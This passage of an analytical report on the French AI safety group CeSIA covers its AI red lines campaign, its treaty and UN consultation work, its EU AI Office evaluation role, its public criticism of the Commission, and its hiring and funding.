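After the summit, CeSIA focused more on international limits on AI. It started and coordinated the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which the journalist and Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa presented at the UN General Assembly. More than 200 people signed it, including 12 Nobel laureates and 10 or 11 former heads of state (CeSIA's own counts differ). Bengio then raised it at the UN Security Council. By December 2025 CeSIA was seeking funding to follow up on the call, so the launch fell between its two SFF recommendations. The 2024 funding may have supported some early preparation.

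The signatures show that CeSIA, still a very small organisation, could bring famous people together around a proposal. Turning that proposal into an agreement between governments is much harder. CeSIA's *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* reports that the organisation helped run a workshop on red lines in February 2026, alongside the next AI summit, in New Delhi. Segerie lists officials from the EU, Japan, Brazil and several other governments among the participants.

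CeSIA also contributed to a model treaty on advanced AI that the Future of Life Institute published in 2026. According to its July 2026 newsletter, *Attachez vos ceintures*, CeSIA worked on the list of practices to ban everywhere, which included autonomous cyberweapons, help with developing weapons of mass destruction, and getting round human control. In the same newsletter, CeSIA reported on its analysis of 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation on governing AI. Safety came up in 73% of them, and binding rules were more popular than voluntary ones, even among companies. People and organisations that write to the UN about governing AI probably favour rules more than most, so the figures are a poor guide to what governments would sign.

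Some people who worry about AI think this kind of work is largely a waste of time. One critic, whom Segerie quoted on LessWrong, expected any AI regulations that activists got passed to be "mostly fake". Segerie replied that SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had come close to being really helpful, and that the AI Act and its Code of Practice had good elements that would reduce the risks if applied. But he doubted they would be applied, because companies can use powerful models internally. He also had some sympathy with the complaint that lobbyists spend much of their time networking. Segerie was defending regulation as a goal, which doesn't show whether CeSIA's own lobbying makes good regulation more likely. The Code of Practice is the best place to look for evidence of that.

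### Evaluation for the EU, and new staff

According to Segerie's CV, CeSIA's work on the code has led to an official role. From 2026 to 2028 he is to help evaluate harmful manipulation for the EU AI Office, in a consortium with Apart Research, Transluce and EquiStamp. His part is mainly risk modelling, or working out how a system could cause harm and how likely that is. This work, if done well, will affect enforcement more directly than another opinion piece could.

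CeSIA also publicly criticises the Commission, to which the AI Office belongs. CeSIA's *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?* objected to a plan to loosen the AI rules and complained that providers would be able to exempt their own systems. On 9 July 2026, CeSIA joined six other European organisations, Bengio, Russell and others in an open letter urging the Commission to enforce the AI Act. The Commission was about to gain the power to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue. CeSIA's independence is useful here, but companies will probably question the findings of an evaluator that also campaigns for strict enforcement.

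In its July newsletter, CeSIA also answered people who blame regulation for Europe's lag in AI. It pointed out that the AI Act did not exist when ChatGPT came out, that the Commission could not yet impose penalties, and that the rules apply equally to all providers. CeSIA is right about the origin of the gap, but these points do not show that the Act does no harm now. CeSIA also replied to people who think Europe is adopting AI too slowly, saying that the Act imposes nothing on users and that its obligations apply to only a handful of leading providers. That argument is stronger because most European companies use these models rather than build them.

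By 2026 CeSIA had partly addressed Neel Nanda's worry that it was trying to do too much. ML4Good had been due to move to its own organisation, and Segerie now describes three tracks of policy work, covering France, Europe and international agreements. CeSIA had become better known but had not grown. Segerie puts the team at seven people, compared with eight employees at the end of 2024.

CeSIA then set out to grow, and in a 2026 recruitment post it advertised for a head of policy analysis, someone to run communications and an assistant to the leadership. None of these is a teaching or technical research job. In the same post, CeSIA said it aimed to build, within 18 months, the capacity to replace AI companies' voluntary promises with binding rules. It wanted evaluations that do not depend on the companies' goodwill and a legal duty to disclose information.

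SFF did not expect to announce its main 2026 awards until September. Except for any Speculation Grant it included, the $145,000 therefore came too late to fund the Red Lines launch, the New Delhi workshop or the July letter. It could help pay the new staff if CeSIA filled the posts.
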